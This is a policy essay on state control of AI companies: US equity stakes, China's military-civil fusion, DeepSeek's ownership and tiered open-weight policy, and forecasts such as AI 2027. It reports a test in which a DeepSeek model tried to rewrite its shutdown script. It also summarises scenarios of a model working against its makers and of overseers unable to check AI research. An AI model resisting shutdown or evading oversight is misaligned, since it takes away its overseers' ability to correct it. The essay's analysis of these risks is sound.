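In September, Press (2026) argued in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the Pentagon had never stated a legal basis for its shareholdings and that the likely ones do not justify them. By then, the holdings included 10 percent of Trilogy Metals and 40 percent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. The Pentagon had also announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of the defense contractor L3Harris.

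The main difficulty is that Title III doesn't expressly let the government take an ownership interest in a private firm, as Inside Government Contracts' *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (2025) notes. By contrast, in 2018 Congress expressly allowed the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, to buy minority stakes. Senator Jack Reed said at a hearing in March 2026 that the legal basis for the Pentagon's deals "appears questionable," according to Defense One (2026).

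Harrell gives the best defense of the government's legal authority to take shares. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president "make provision" for developing production capacity without regard to the limits in other laws, as long as Congress has appropriated the money. Nothing in it rules out taking shares if the company agrees. He reads the CHIPS Act in a similar way, since it lets the Commerce Department make deals on whatever terms it considers appropriate. In 2022 the Senate declined to adopt an amendment that would have required the department to take equity or warrants from chipmakers, but it did not forbid the department from taking them.

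This defense is fairly strong for MP Materials, where the government's purchase of new shares paid for a mine and factory much as a loan would have. It would be weaker for OpenAI, because giving shares to the government would not finance any production. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed for the AI stakes.

Courts may never settle the question, since a company that agreed to a deal has little reason to sue. Harrell expects that to change if officials regularly demand shares in return for permits and licenses. For example, if the Commerce Department had asked for Anthropic shares in exchange for lifting its June export controls, the company could have pointed to the 2018 export law, which forbids charging fees to consider a license application.

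Congress could remove the doubt. The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would define and limit equity investments (Gillman, 2026, *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments*). A Senate proposal would give the Pentagon a standing power to make them. The Cato Institute (2026) opposes both. It argues that Congress can give grants to small suppliers that need money, which would not leave the government with an interest in their share prices.

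### Regulator and investor

That objection is more serious for AI developers, because the government also reviews their models. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI, and its testers wanted to delay a model's release by a month. If the delay cut the company's value by 2 percent, the public's stake would lose about $850 million. The testers' own pay wouldn't change, but a president who had promised that the shares would make people rich might pressure the testers to approve the model sooner.

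The government already profits from AI companies because it taxes corporate income at 21 percent. If a financial interest were enough to corrupt a regulator, any tax on profits would do so. But the tax applies to all companies, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to hold back its competitors. OpenAI's plan to include every large developer would reduce this favoritism, but it would still leave out start-ups and would not reduce the temptation to go easy on the whole industry.

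Officials could also use their power to delay model releases to pressure companies into giving up shares. Techdirt describes the proposed stake as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies, and OpenAI's 5 percent offer became public only days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model. Altman had already been promoting the idea for more than a year, so the delay can't have prompted it, but it may have made OpenAI more willing to name a figure.

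The case for sharing the gains is still strong. AI developers trained their models on the work of millions of people and built on publicly funded research. Income tax may also miss much of the wealth, since a company that reinvests everything and reports no profit pays little tax, however valuable it becomes. RadicalxChange's *Two radical ways to share AI ownership* adds that shares people own are harder to take away than tax-funded payments, which last only as long as they are politically convenient.

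Most of this benefit doesn't require control. A fund could hold non-voting shares in many companies, under managers who have no contact with the people who test models. Sanders would reject that, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. His commission would itself face the conflict, because voting to stop a profitable model would also reduce the annual payments it sends to every American.

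Putting the shares in Trump Accounts would take them out of officials' control, but millions of families would then lose money whenever the government held back a model. RadicalxChange considers it an advantage that part-owners have a reason to support AI. However, an official deciding whether to stop a release would face voters with a direct financial interest in letting it go ahead.

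## China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of joining civilian and military technology, industry and talent. It covers fields from logistics to satellites, and AI is one of its priorities. Officials get their power over AI companies from contracts, investments, licensing rules, travel limits and Communist Party organizations inside private firms, rather than from the policy alone. Many of these tools have American counterparts, but the party organizations do not.

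### Origins and a fading phrase

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, partly to make them more efficient. His successors gradually reversed the emphasis. President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Under Xi Jinping, the main goal became bringing civilian companies and their inventions into defense work.

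Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in March 2015. In January 2017 the Party leadership set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to make ministries, provinces and the armed forces carry it out. That October the Party wrote the strategy into its constitution.

Officials have since used the phrase less. The five-year plan of March 2021, for example, refers instead to integrated national strategic systems and capabilities. McFaul and colleagues consider the reasons unclear but see no change in the goals. Foreign reaction probably played a part. In May 2020 President Trump ordered officials to deny visas to students and researchers from universities involved in the strategy, so a Chinese university that advertised its role risked losing partners abroad. But Xi had already used wording close to the newer phrase in 2017, so he may have wanted a broader term.

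### The aim and its execution

State-owned conglomerates have long dominated Chinese arms production and have had little contact with the country's commercial technology companies. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that the strategy was an attempt to fix this, and that American officials had written as if it had already succeeded. Kania and Laskai found no law that requires companies to take part, although Vice President Mike Pence and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had both said that Chinese law forced companies to share their technology with the military. Legislators introduced a draft law on military-civil fusion in 2018 but made little progress with it, and Chinese experts complained that the weak legal basis was holding the policy back.

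Chinese experts estimated that only about 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defense work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies that wanted military customers struggled with licenses and secrecy rules, and most could earn more from civilians. More than 35 investment funds had promised $68.5 billion for military-civil fusion since 2015. But some funds may have raised less than they announced, and others may have passed the money back to state-owned arms makers.

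*China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021) was similarly skeptical, and suggested that the strategy might be another example of China struggling to bring market forces into its state sector. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the strategy was nonetheless a consequential part of Beijing's effort to overtake the United States. These judgments are compatible, since a policy can be important before it works well, but all of them predate most of the generative AI boom.

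### Military contracts for AI

McFaul and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how military-civil fusion is carried out. They used keyword searches and language models to collect 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two, and sorted companies by their self-reported ownership.

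| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts won | Disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The figure of 410 is estimated from the study's averages. On that basis, the companies reporting no state ownership won about 48 percent of these contracts but only 26 percent of the disclosed value. Their 764 contracts were 27 percent of all 2,857. The true share could be higher because the study didn't classify organizations that won only one contract.

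Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan. The drone is one of the first complete weapons systems known to have come from outside the state-owned arms makers. The most successful newcomer, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech translation system and one for a decision-support system.

The study's data leaves out classified contracts and most of the notices from early 2023, and about a quarter of the notices give no value. The study also defines companies without state ownership broadly. Tengden counts as one, despite large investments from two provincial governments, because it doesn't describe itself as state-owned. The study also could not establish that military-civil fusion caused the change. Many of the newer suppliers started between 2015 and 2017, soon after Xi elevated the strategy,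 but Chinese technology companies of all kinds were multiplying then.

On the published evidence, the contracts also seem too small to give the military much influence over a frontier developer, which could refuse the work without much financial harm. Those with disclosed values came to $535.5 million over two years. The AI company DeepSeek raised about 30 times as much in one funding round in October 2026. But secret contracts may be much larger. CSET judged in an earlier study that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military, which suggests that the public notices cover only part of the total.

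### State money, computing and special shares

National and local governments invest directly in Chinese AI companies. Cities hand out vouchers for computing time, and the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. These subsidies openly steer companies toward domestic hardware. It is harder to show that they influence which models a company trains, since a start-up would probably want cheap computing whatever it planned to train.

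In a few companies the state has taken a special share, usually 1 percent, that comes with a board seat. In 2021 an entity backed by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A related fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Company records document these purchases, but how the directors have used their positions is mostly inferred. ByteDance has said its arrangement was a condition for holding Chinese media licenses and doesn't affect its business abroad.

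A special share held by the Chinese state resembles the US government's golden share in US Steel, but it may cover only one subsidiary. A director appointed through a share in a video subsidiary could object to what the service shows, but wouldn't necessarily learn about a training run elsewhere in the group. No special share in DeepSeek is publicly known.

### Party organizations and the intelligence law

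The Communist Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more Party members to form a Party organization, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. Most large technology companies therefore have one. These organizations can pass on official priorities and may help officials learn what is happening inside the company. But according to Kania and Laskai, research on corporate governance found that even state-owned companies often complied with Party orders only symbolically. Among private companies, the political connections of the board or chief executive were the best predictor of compliance.

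The National Intelligence Law of 2017 gives the state more direct power. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Chinese officials point out that Article 8 tells the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organizations, but the law doesn't create an independent court to enforce this.

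If an intelligence officer asked an AI company for a foreign diplomat's chat records, the company would have little legal basis for refusing and couldn't tell the diplomat. The intelligence law would apply less clearly to an order to build a targeting model for the navy, because designing weapons isn't ordinarily intelligence work. Other security laws contain equally vague duties. Kania and Laskai doubted that any of them could support a regular system of forced technology transfer, but added that in an extreme case officials wouldn't need a law to get what they wanted. The lack of public cases proves little, because officials could have used the intelligence law on an AI developer without outsiders finding out.

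### Registration before release

Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has required companies to register AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the Chinese public. A company first tests its model and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which forwards the application to Beijing. The technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks such as threats to state power, discrimination and privacy violations. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions that it shouldn't answer. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services.

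China's registration requirement gives the state a formal power over release that American officials lack, since the US review system is voluntary. It also affects training, because a company has to build a model that can pass. But the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a model with dangerous hacking abilities and use it internally without registering it. Officials may also delay an application for political reasons, but outsiders can rarely tell because the published list shows only successful applications.

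### Limits on travel, foreign sales and exports

Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. By late September, officials had begun telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short holidays, according to a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected the list of people who needed approval to grow. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies.

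The government has not published that list, but it has published related rules. Since September 15, officials have been able to stop people from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security," according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The state-run China Daily described the rule more narrowly, as covering people suspected of breaking export-control or technology trade rules, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). An engineer going to a conference isn't suspected of anything, and the approval system was in use months before the rules took effect, so it must have begun on some other basis, perhaps only an instruction to employers.

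The Chinese government also eventually made Meta undo its $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, and took steps to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Beijing intervened even though Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore before the sale.

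On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and restricting exports of another 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents and computing clusters, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The ministries accepted comments until November 15. They said the revision was routine and cited the danger of attacks on critical systems using AI-generated malicious code.

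AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover models containing restricted technology that a company deploys abroad, but not foreigners' use of an API to reach a model on the developer's own servers. A Chinese developer could keep serving a customer in Jakarta from Hangzhou, but might need a license to install the same model in a Jakarta data center. The US order against Anthropic in June did cut off that kind of remote access.

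### Who owns and supports DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. R1 performed close to the best American models, and Liang was soon meeting China's top leaders. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. Liang then led its first funding round himself, which let him keep control, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

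In October DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. These institutions provided about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two securities firms each invested between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into each round and probably provided nearly all the state money in the first.

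State investors provided about 19 percent of the money across the two rounds, but their share of the company must be smaller because Liang and other earlier owners still own much of it. They may also have few direct votes. Registration records list the new investors as members of a separate partnership set up for the round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Whoever manages such a partnership normally votes its shares, so China Mobile's influence would depend on an agreement that isn't public.

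Liang had commercial reasons to take the money. DeepSeek doubled the size of the round because Nvidia's chips were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended. It is not known whether officials also pressed him to accept state investors. Tencent, the largest private investor, put 10 billion yuan into each round, so DeepSeek had other sources of money.

The state's influence on training is easier to see in the choice of chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's processors. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and tried to use Huawei's to run the finished model. Officials evidently had enough influence to get DeepSeek to try training on Huawei's chips, but the company could still switch to Nvidia's when that didn't work.

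In March 2025 The Information reported that the government of Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, was screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. It also reported that High-Flyer was holding some employees' passports. Because High-Flyer held the passports, rather than the government, outsiders can't tell whether the firm was acting on an order or anticipating one.

In September 2026, according to InternetUA, the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and a competitor, Moonshot AI, on suspicion of passing users' questions to Anthropic's Claude. Yet a month later, state investors put more than 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek.

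### Does DeepSeek work for the military?

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek's support went beyond making its models freely available and that PLA procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the claims, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions.

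That October, Reuters found procurement notices and research papers describing military uses of DeepSeek's models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used them. But DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use them for almost anything. Norinco could download a model, run it on its own machines and adapt it for a vehicle without asking or telling DeepSeek. So although references to DeepSeek in military documents are good evidence that the military uses its models, they are weak evidence that the company helps.

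Stronger evidence would be a contract with DeepSeek itself, engineers assigned to a military unit, or a version of a model that the public can't get. The American official may have had secret information of this kind, but also had a reason to make DeepSeek look dangerous, since the US government was trying to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers.

Open release also leaves the military free to decide how it uses a model. The PLA can get a DeepSeek model without negotiating anything, whereas the Pentagon has to negotiate with Anthropic over the permitted uses of Claude. DeepSeek could restrict uses in a future model's license, but it couldn't see whether a military unit on a closed network complied.

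### DeepSeek's limits on open models

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could end automatic publication of its best models. DeepSeek will approve each model separately for its own online service and for download, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek sorts its models into three tiers by capability. The company may publish the weights of a model weaker than the best open one. If a model matches or beats the best open one, the company must first do more analysis, reduce the risks and approve the release. If a model reaches the global frontier, the company may publish the weights only with documented evidence that the model is safely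 below certain red lines.

DeepSeek assigns the tiers separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a new model were ordinary at chemistry but as good at hacking as the best closed models, it would be in the top tier for hacking. DeepSeek would then have to withhold the weights until it had the evidence, even if the model already ran on its website. Testers must also try the model without the online service's filters, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

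Such filters can reduce unsafe behavior. In a test shortly before the policy appeared, the safety organization Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite a script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of cases without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek's red lines draw on a risk framework from Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

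DeepSeek issued the policy, and no published evidence shows that officials ordered it. The timing suggests that officials may have influenced it, since it came out less than three weeks after the comment period on the export controls ended. The draft controls exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public, but Xinhua's account leaves it unclear whether the first release of a new model's weights would need a license. A company that already withholds its most dangerous models is better placed to ask for lenient treatment. DeepSeek may also simply have concluded that its models were becoming dangerous, as American developers had earlier concluded about theirs.

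Developers were still publishing weights in August 2026, when Webster (2026) examined in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* whether Beijing would force them to stop, as observers had predicted since R1. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), published in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke argued that the government was using its October proposal to show that it could stop the releases.

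Beijing has good reasons to allow the open release of AI models for now. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links open release to China's shortage of computing power. A Brazilian bank that downloads a Chinese model, for example, runs it on its own machines, so China gains a user without using scarce chips. The foundation also quotes a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. China doesn't need to publish every model to get these advantages, so a tiered system would preserve most of them.

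### Alibaba and Zhipu

Chinese AI companies have several kinds of relationship with the state, and DeepSeek's is one of them. Alibaba is a large publicly traded company with businesses abroad, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Its founder | A group of senior managers, with shares traded in New York and Hong Kong | Its founders, with shares traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 |
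| Known state investment | About 19% of the money raised in 2026 | A 1% special share in a media subsidiary | Investments by funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu |
| US allegation | Willing help for military and intelligence work | Technical help for military operations against US targets | Help with military modernization |
| Company's response | No answer to Reuters | Denial | Denial |

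The allegation against Alibaba comes from a White House memo that the Financial Times reported in November 2025. The newspaper couldn't verify the allegation. The US Commerce Department made its allegation against Zhipu in January 2025, when it restricted American exports to the company.

Alibaba has the most to lose from doing military work openly. By March 2026, its Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the most of any model family, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Foreign customers might abandon them if Alibaba became known as a defense contractor. Alibaba would also have trouble becoming one, because companies with foreign investors generally couldn't get licenses for sensitive military projects, as Kania and Laskai found. The security company Qihoo 360 left the American stock market and relisted in China, apparently to prove its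 loyalty. DeepSeek, whose investors are mostly Chinese, would face fewer obstacles of this kind.

Zhipu depended on public money earlier than DeepSeek did, but the city funds that invested in it may not share the PLA's aims. Funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all announced investments in March 2025. Cities usually want offices, jobs and tax revenue in return, and a company that several cities are competing to fund can bargain over what it provides. State ownership can therefore bring Zhipu several public investors with different demands, none of whom controls it alone.

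### Arms of the state or companies that bargain?

Some American officials treat Chinese AI companies as arms of the state. The travel limits and the Manus case support this view, since the government overrode private individuals and companies on decisions they would normally make themselves. The government can also turn to other developers if one resists. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI to US security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

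Other evidence is consistent with companies bargaining with officials. When the CAC demanded user data from the ride-hailing company Didi, it supplied paper printouts, which were much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring program. Kania and Laskai cite both cases as signs that companies can resist or delay orders that hurt their business, but not as signs that they are independent.

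These examples are old, however, and regulators later punished the companies for their independence. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticized them. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year. In 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan for data violations, after the company had listed in New York despite the regulator's concerns. Executives who remember these cases probably resist less, and more quietly, than before.

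Whether a company can bargain probably depends on how much the top leadership cares about the issue and whether agencies agree. DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia chips because a failed training run would have benefited nobody. Cities compete to invest in Zhipu because Beijing lets them. The leadership seems set on keeping leading researchers and important start-ups in China, and there is little sign of companies winning exceptions. The state therefore has the firmest control over staffing, foreign ownership and release to the Chinese public. Companies still seem to make most decisions about training, though they are limited by the chips they can get.

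### Recourse and public refusal

Chinese companies can sue government agencies over matters such as permits and fines, and they sometimes win. But the Administrative Litigation Law bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in national defense and foreign affairs. The Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, so a company in Manus's position cannot appeal within China.

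American law has similar gaps for export controls and security clearances. The larger difference is that a company can challenge the government's motives in an American court. Anthropic did so, with mixed results, after publicly refusing the Pentagon's terms. A Chinese developer that did the same would risk its registration, its funding and its executives' ability to travel, and couldn't count on the courts or the press to take up its case.

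The absence of public refusals in China doesn't prove that companies always comply. A developer could say that its engineers are busy, deliver a weak version of what officials asked for, or ask a friendly ministry to intervene, and outsiders might never know. This quiet resistance protects a company's interests better than its principles, because it stops working once anyone has to explain it.

Weak legal protection can also undermine military-civil fusion by discouraging companies from working with the military. Kania and Laskai consider the rule of law an essential part of American cooperation between companies and the military, because it lets companies innovate with less fear that the government or a state-owned competitor will take their technology. A Chinese start-up that makes a navigation system for drones, for example, might worry that a state-owned arms maker would copy it and that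 a court would not help. If the start-up can sell the system to farmers instead, it has a good reason to avoid the military.

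## How control may shift as AI becomes strategically decisive

American AI companies still decide most of what they train, and the government has mostly influenced who may use the resulting models. That could change if AI starts to determine which country would win a war. Since at least 2024, forecasters have been predicting how control would shift, and enough has happened to check some of their predictions.

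### Three forecasts

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would return to civilian products once the most dangerous period was over.

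The deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction hasn't passed. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June, graded it "open" because national security officials were more involved but the project he predicted did not exist. That was still true in early December. Congress is nowhere near spending trillions. Aschenbrenner was right that private investment would soar, and that models' hacking abilities might be what alarmed Washington.

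Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was to expect open models to fade. The scorecard put two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, only three to six months behind the best American ones. A reader objected that this gap was still long enough to keep the arms race urgent. The reviewer replied that, with a gap this short, guarding a model delays rivals but doesn't deny them the technology. A few months could be decisive if AI is doing most of the research, as Aschenbrenner assumed it would be. Otherwise, it is hard to justify merging an industry to protect so short a lead.

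*Soft Nationalization* predicted the general direction better. Its list of partial measures included government approval of customers and early access to models, and versions of both appeared in 2026. But Cheng and Katzke expected control to build up gradually, and so far controls have been imposed and then removed. Biden's reporting duty lasted about a year, and the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. They also expected Washington to avoid actions that held back American AI research, but in June the government cut off Anthropic's foreign researchers from the company's best models.

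*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials a model that is almost as good as the best human hackers. A White House staffer drafts a memo with options up to full nationalization, but the president only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract. China steals the model anyway. In October, an employee leaks a warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers, and the public is furious. The government then expands the contract to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after staff protest.

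In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. Because the competitors' leaders get places in the merged project, they accept token payments and don't sue, so no court enforces the Act's legal limits.

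Most of these events aren't due yet. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, or a year or so later if growth in computing slowed. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had thought the scenario too fast, found a year later that many of the scenario's predictions looked close to reality.

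The scenario was right that companies would hold back their strongest models, but it has been less accurate about politics. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. The real leaders were within about two months of each other in the February grading, so the government had no obvious company to merge the others into. The scenario's Pentagon draws closer to a single supplier, while the real one excluded a leading developer and signed up eight suppliers. The September accord created board committees with no government members. Use of the Defense Production Act has so far only been threatened, against a leading developer instead of the trailing ones.

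*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that a forecast of this kind makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Officials who believe a race is inevitable have a reason to start racing. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, so these forecasts do reach people who could act on them. If a state project does begin, it will be hard to tell how much the forecasts helped bring it about.

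### What moves control toward the state

Theft is probably the strongest reason for the state to step in. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy a model in less than two hours, taking about 4 percent from each of some 25 servers slowly enough to avoid an obvious surge in traffic. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team right after the theft. A company can improve its defenses, but it can't run spies in Beijing or threaten to retaliate. Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders can't verify that, but officials who believe it will want their own people inside the companies.

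Secrecy then gives officials more control over who works at OpenBrain. The company's contract soon requires a security clearance for everyone who works on its models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to some employees who sympathize with AI safety, because they might leak. A measure against Chinese spies also removes some of the people most likely to object to what the company is doing.

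A company's veto over AI becomes harder to accept as AI gains military value. Aschenbrenner argued that nobody would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal, and that superintelligence would be at least as powerful a weapon. He noted that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. By that standard, even the state project he described would leave an unusual amount in private hands.

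Public fear gives politicians support for acting, and some of the pressure to act comes from inside the industry. In July, employees asked Washington to help plan a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

A company that disliked the result would have trouble leaving the country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the president can use export controls and emergency economic powers to block the transfer of money, equipment or model weights abroad. The president can use both without a new vote in Congress.

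### What keeps control with the company

Officials can control only what they understand, and AI research becomes harder to understand as models do more of it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, people need several days to check a day's work by the company OpenBrain's model. If they needed three, reviewers would have checked only ten days' work after 30 days. They would have to choose between stopping the company while they caught up and trusting its account of the rest. When the president asks whether the models are really on America's side, OpenBrain wrongly assures him that they are fully obedient.

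Military value also increases the state's dependence on the company, as the Pentagon's slow move off Claude showed.

Automating research would make a company easier for the state to take over, but it would also free its executives from depending on their staff. In the scenario, employees save the chief executive's job by protesting. Such a protest would have little force once nobody needed the employees' work.

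### A bargaining example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real negotiation. Suppose a state and a company can create 100 units of value by working together. If they don't agree, the company gets 0 beyond what it would earn anyway, and the state gets the value of its best alternative, $s$. They split the gain from agreeing equally, so the company receives

$$\frac{100 - s}{2}.$$

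| Situation | State's alternative | Company gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival supplier is nearly as good | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Rivals fall behind | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Rivals are behind, but the state can compel the company | 50 | 25 | 75 |

If the state can turn to a good rival, an agreement with the company adds only 30 in value, and the company gets half of that, or 15. If the rivals fall behind, an agreement adds 90, and the company's share triples to 45. If the state also has a legal power that would give it 50 without the company's consent, the company's share falls to 25, even if the state never uses the power.

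Compulsion helps a government only when it yields more than the government's other options. If compelling one company would yield something worth 50 to the government, but a rival company already offers something worth 70, the power to compel adds nothing. This roughly fits events in 2026, when the Pentagon had less need to threaten Anthropic with the Defense Production Act once it had signed up other suppliers.

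The state can also gain by making refusal worse for the company. Suppose the state could impose a loss of 20 on a company that refused in the third case. Agreement would then add 70 in total, and the company would end up with 15 (half of 70, minus the 20) instead of 25. Export controls and exclusion from contracts both work this way.

The bargaining model assumes that both sides know all these values, but officials may not know how good a rival is until they have switched. It also ignores how those values can change over time. A copy of an AI model obtained by compulsion might be worth 50 in spring and 20 by fall, because the state would still need the company to improve it. The total of 100 isn't fixed either. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, a company that expects to keep 25 instead of 45 will invest less, which may leave less to divide.

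The state is also not a single bargainer, since the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Mythos while the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude. The power to halt a model is harder to divide than money. Most importantly, the example leaves out the public. A deal worth 100 to the two parties could do the public far more than 100 in harm, and the parties would still gain by making it.

### One merged project or several

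The best argument for merging the developers is that it could allow more time for safety work. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces a model that speeds up research 70 times with a more transparent one that speeds it up only 20 times. It can accept the slower pace because the merger gives it five times as much computing power as its Chinese competitor. Separate companies would struggle to make the same choice, because whichever slowed down first could lose its customers to the others.

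Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought examined this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accepted that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but thought it might intensify the race with China. A single project could spend more on security, but would also be a more valuable target. They tentatively opposed centralizing, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one organization.

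Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual argument for a national project undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project succeeded. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control, and whoever did control it could override democratic limits at home.

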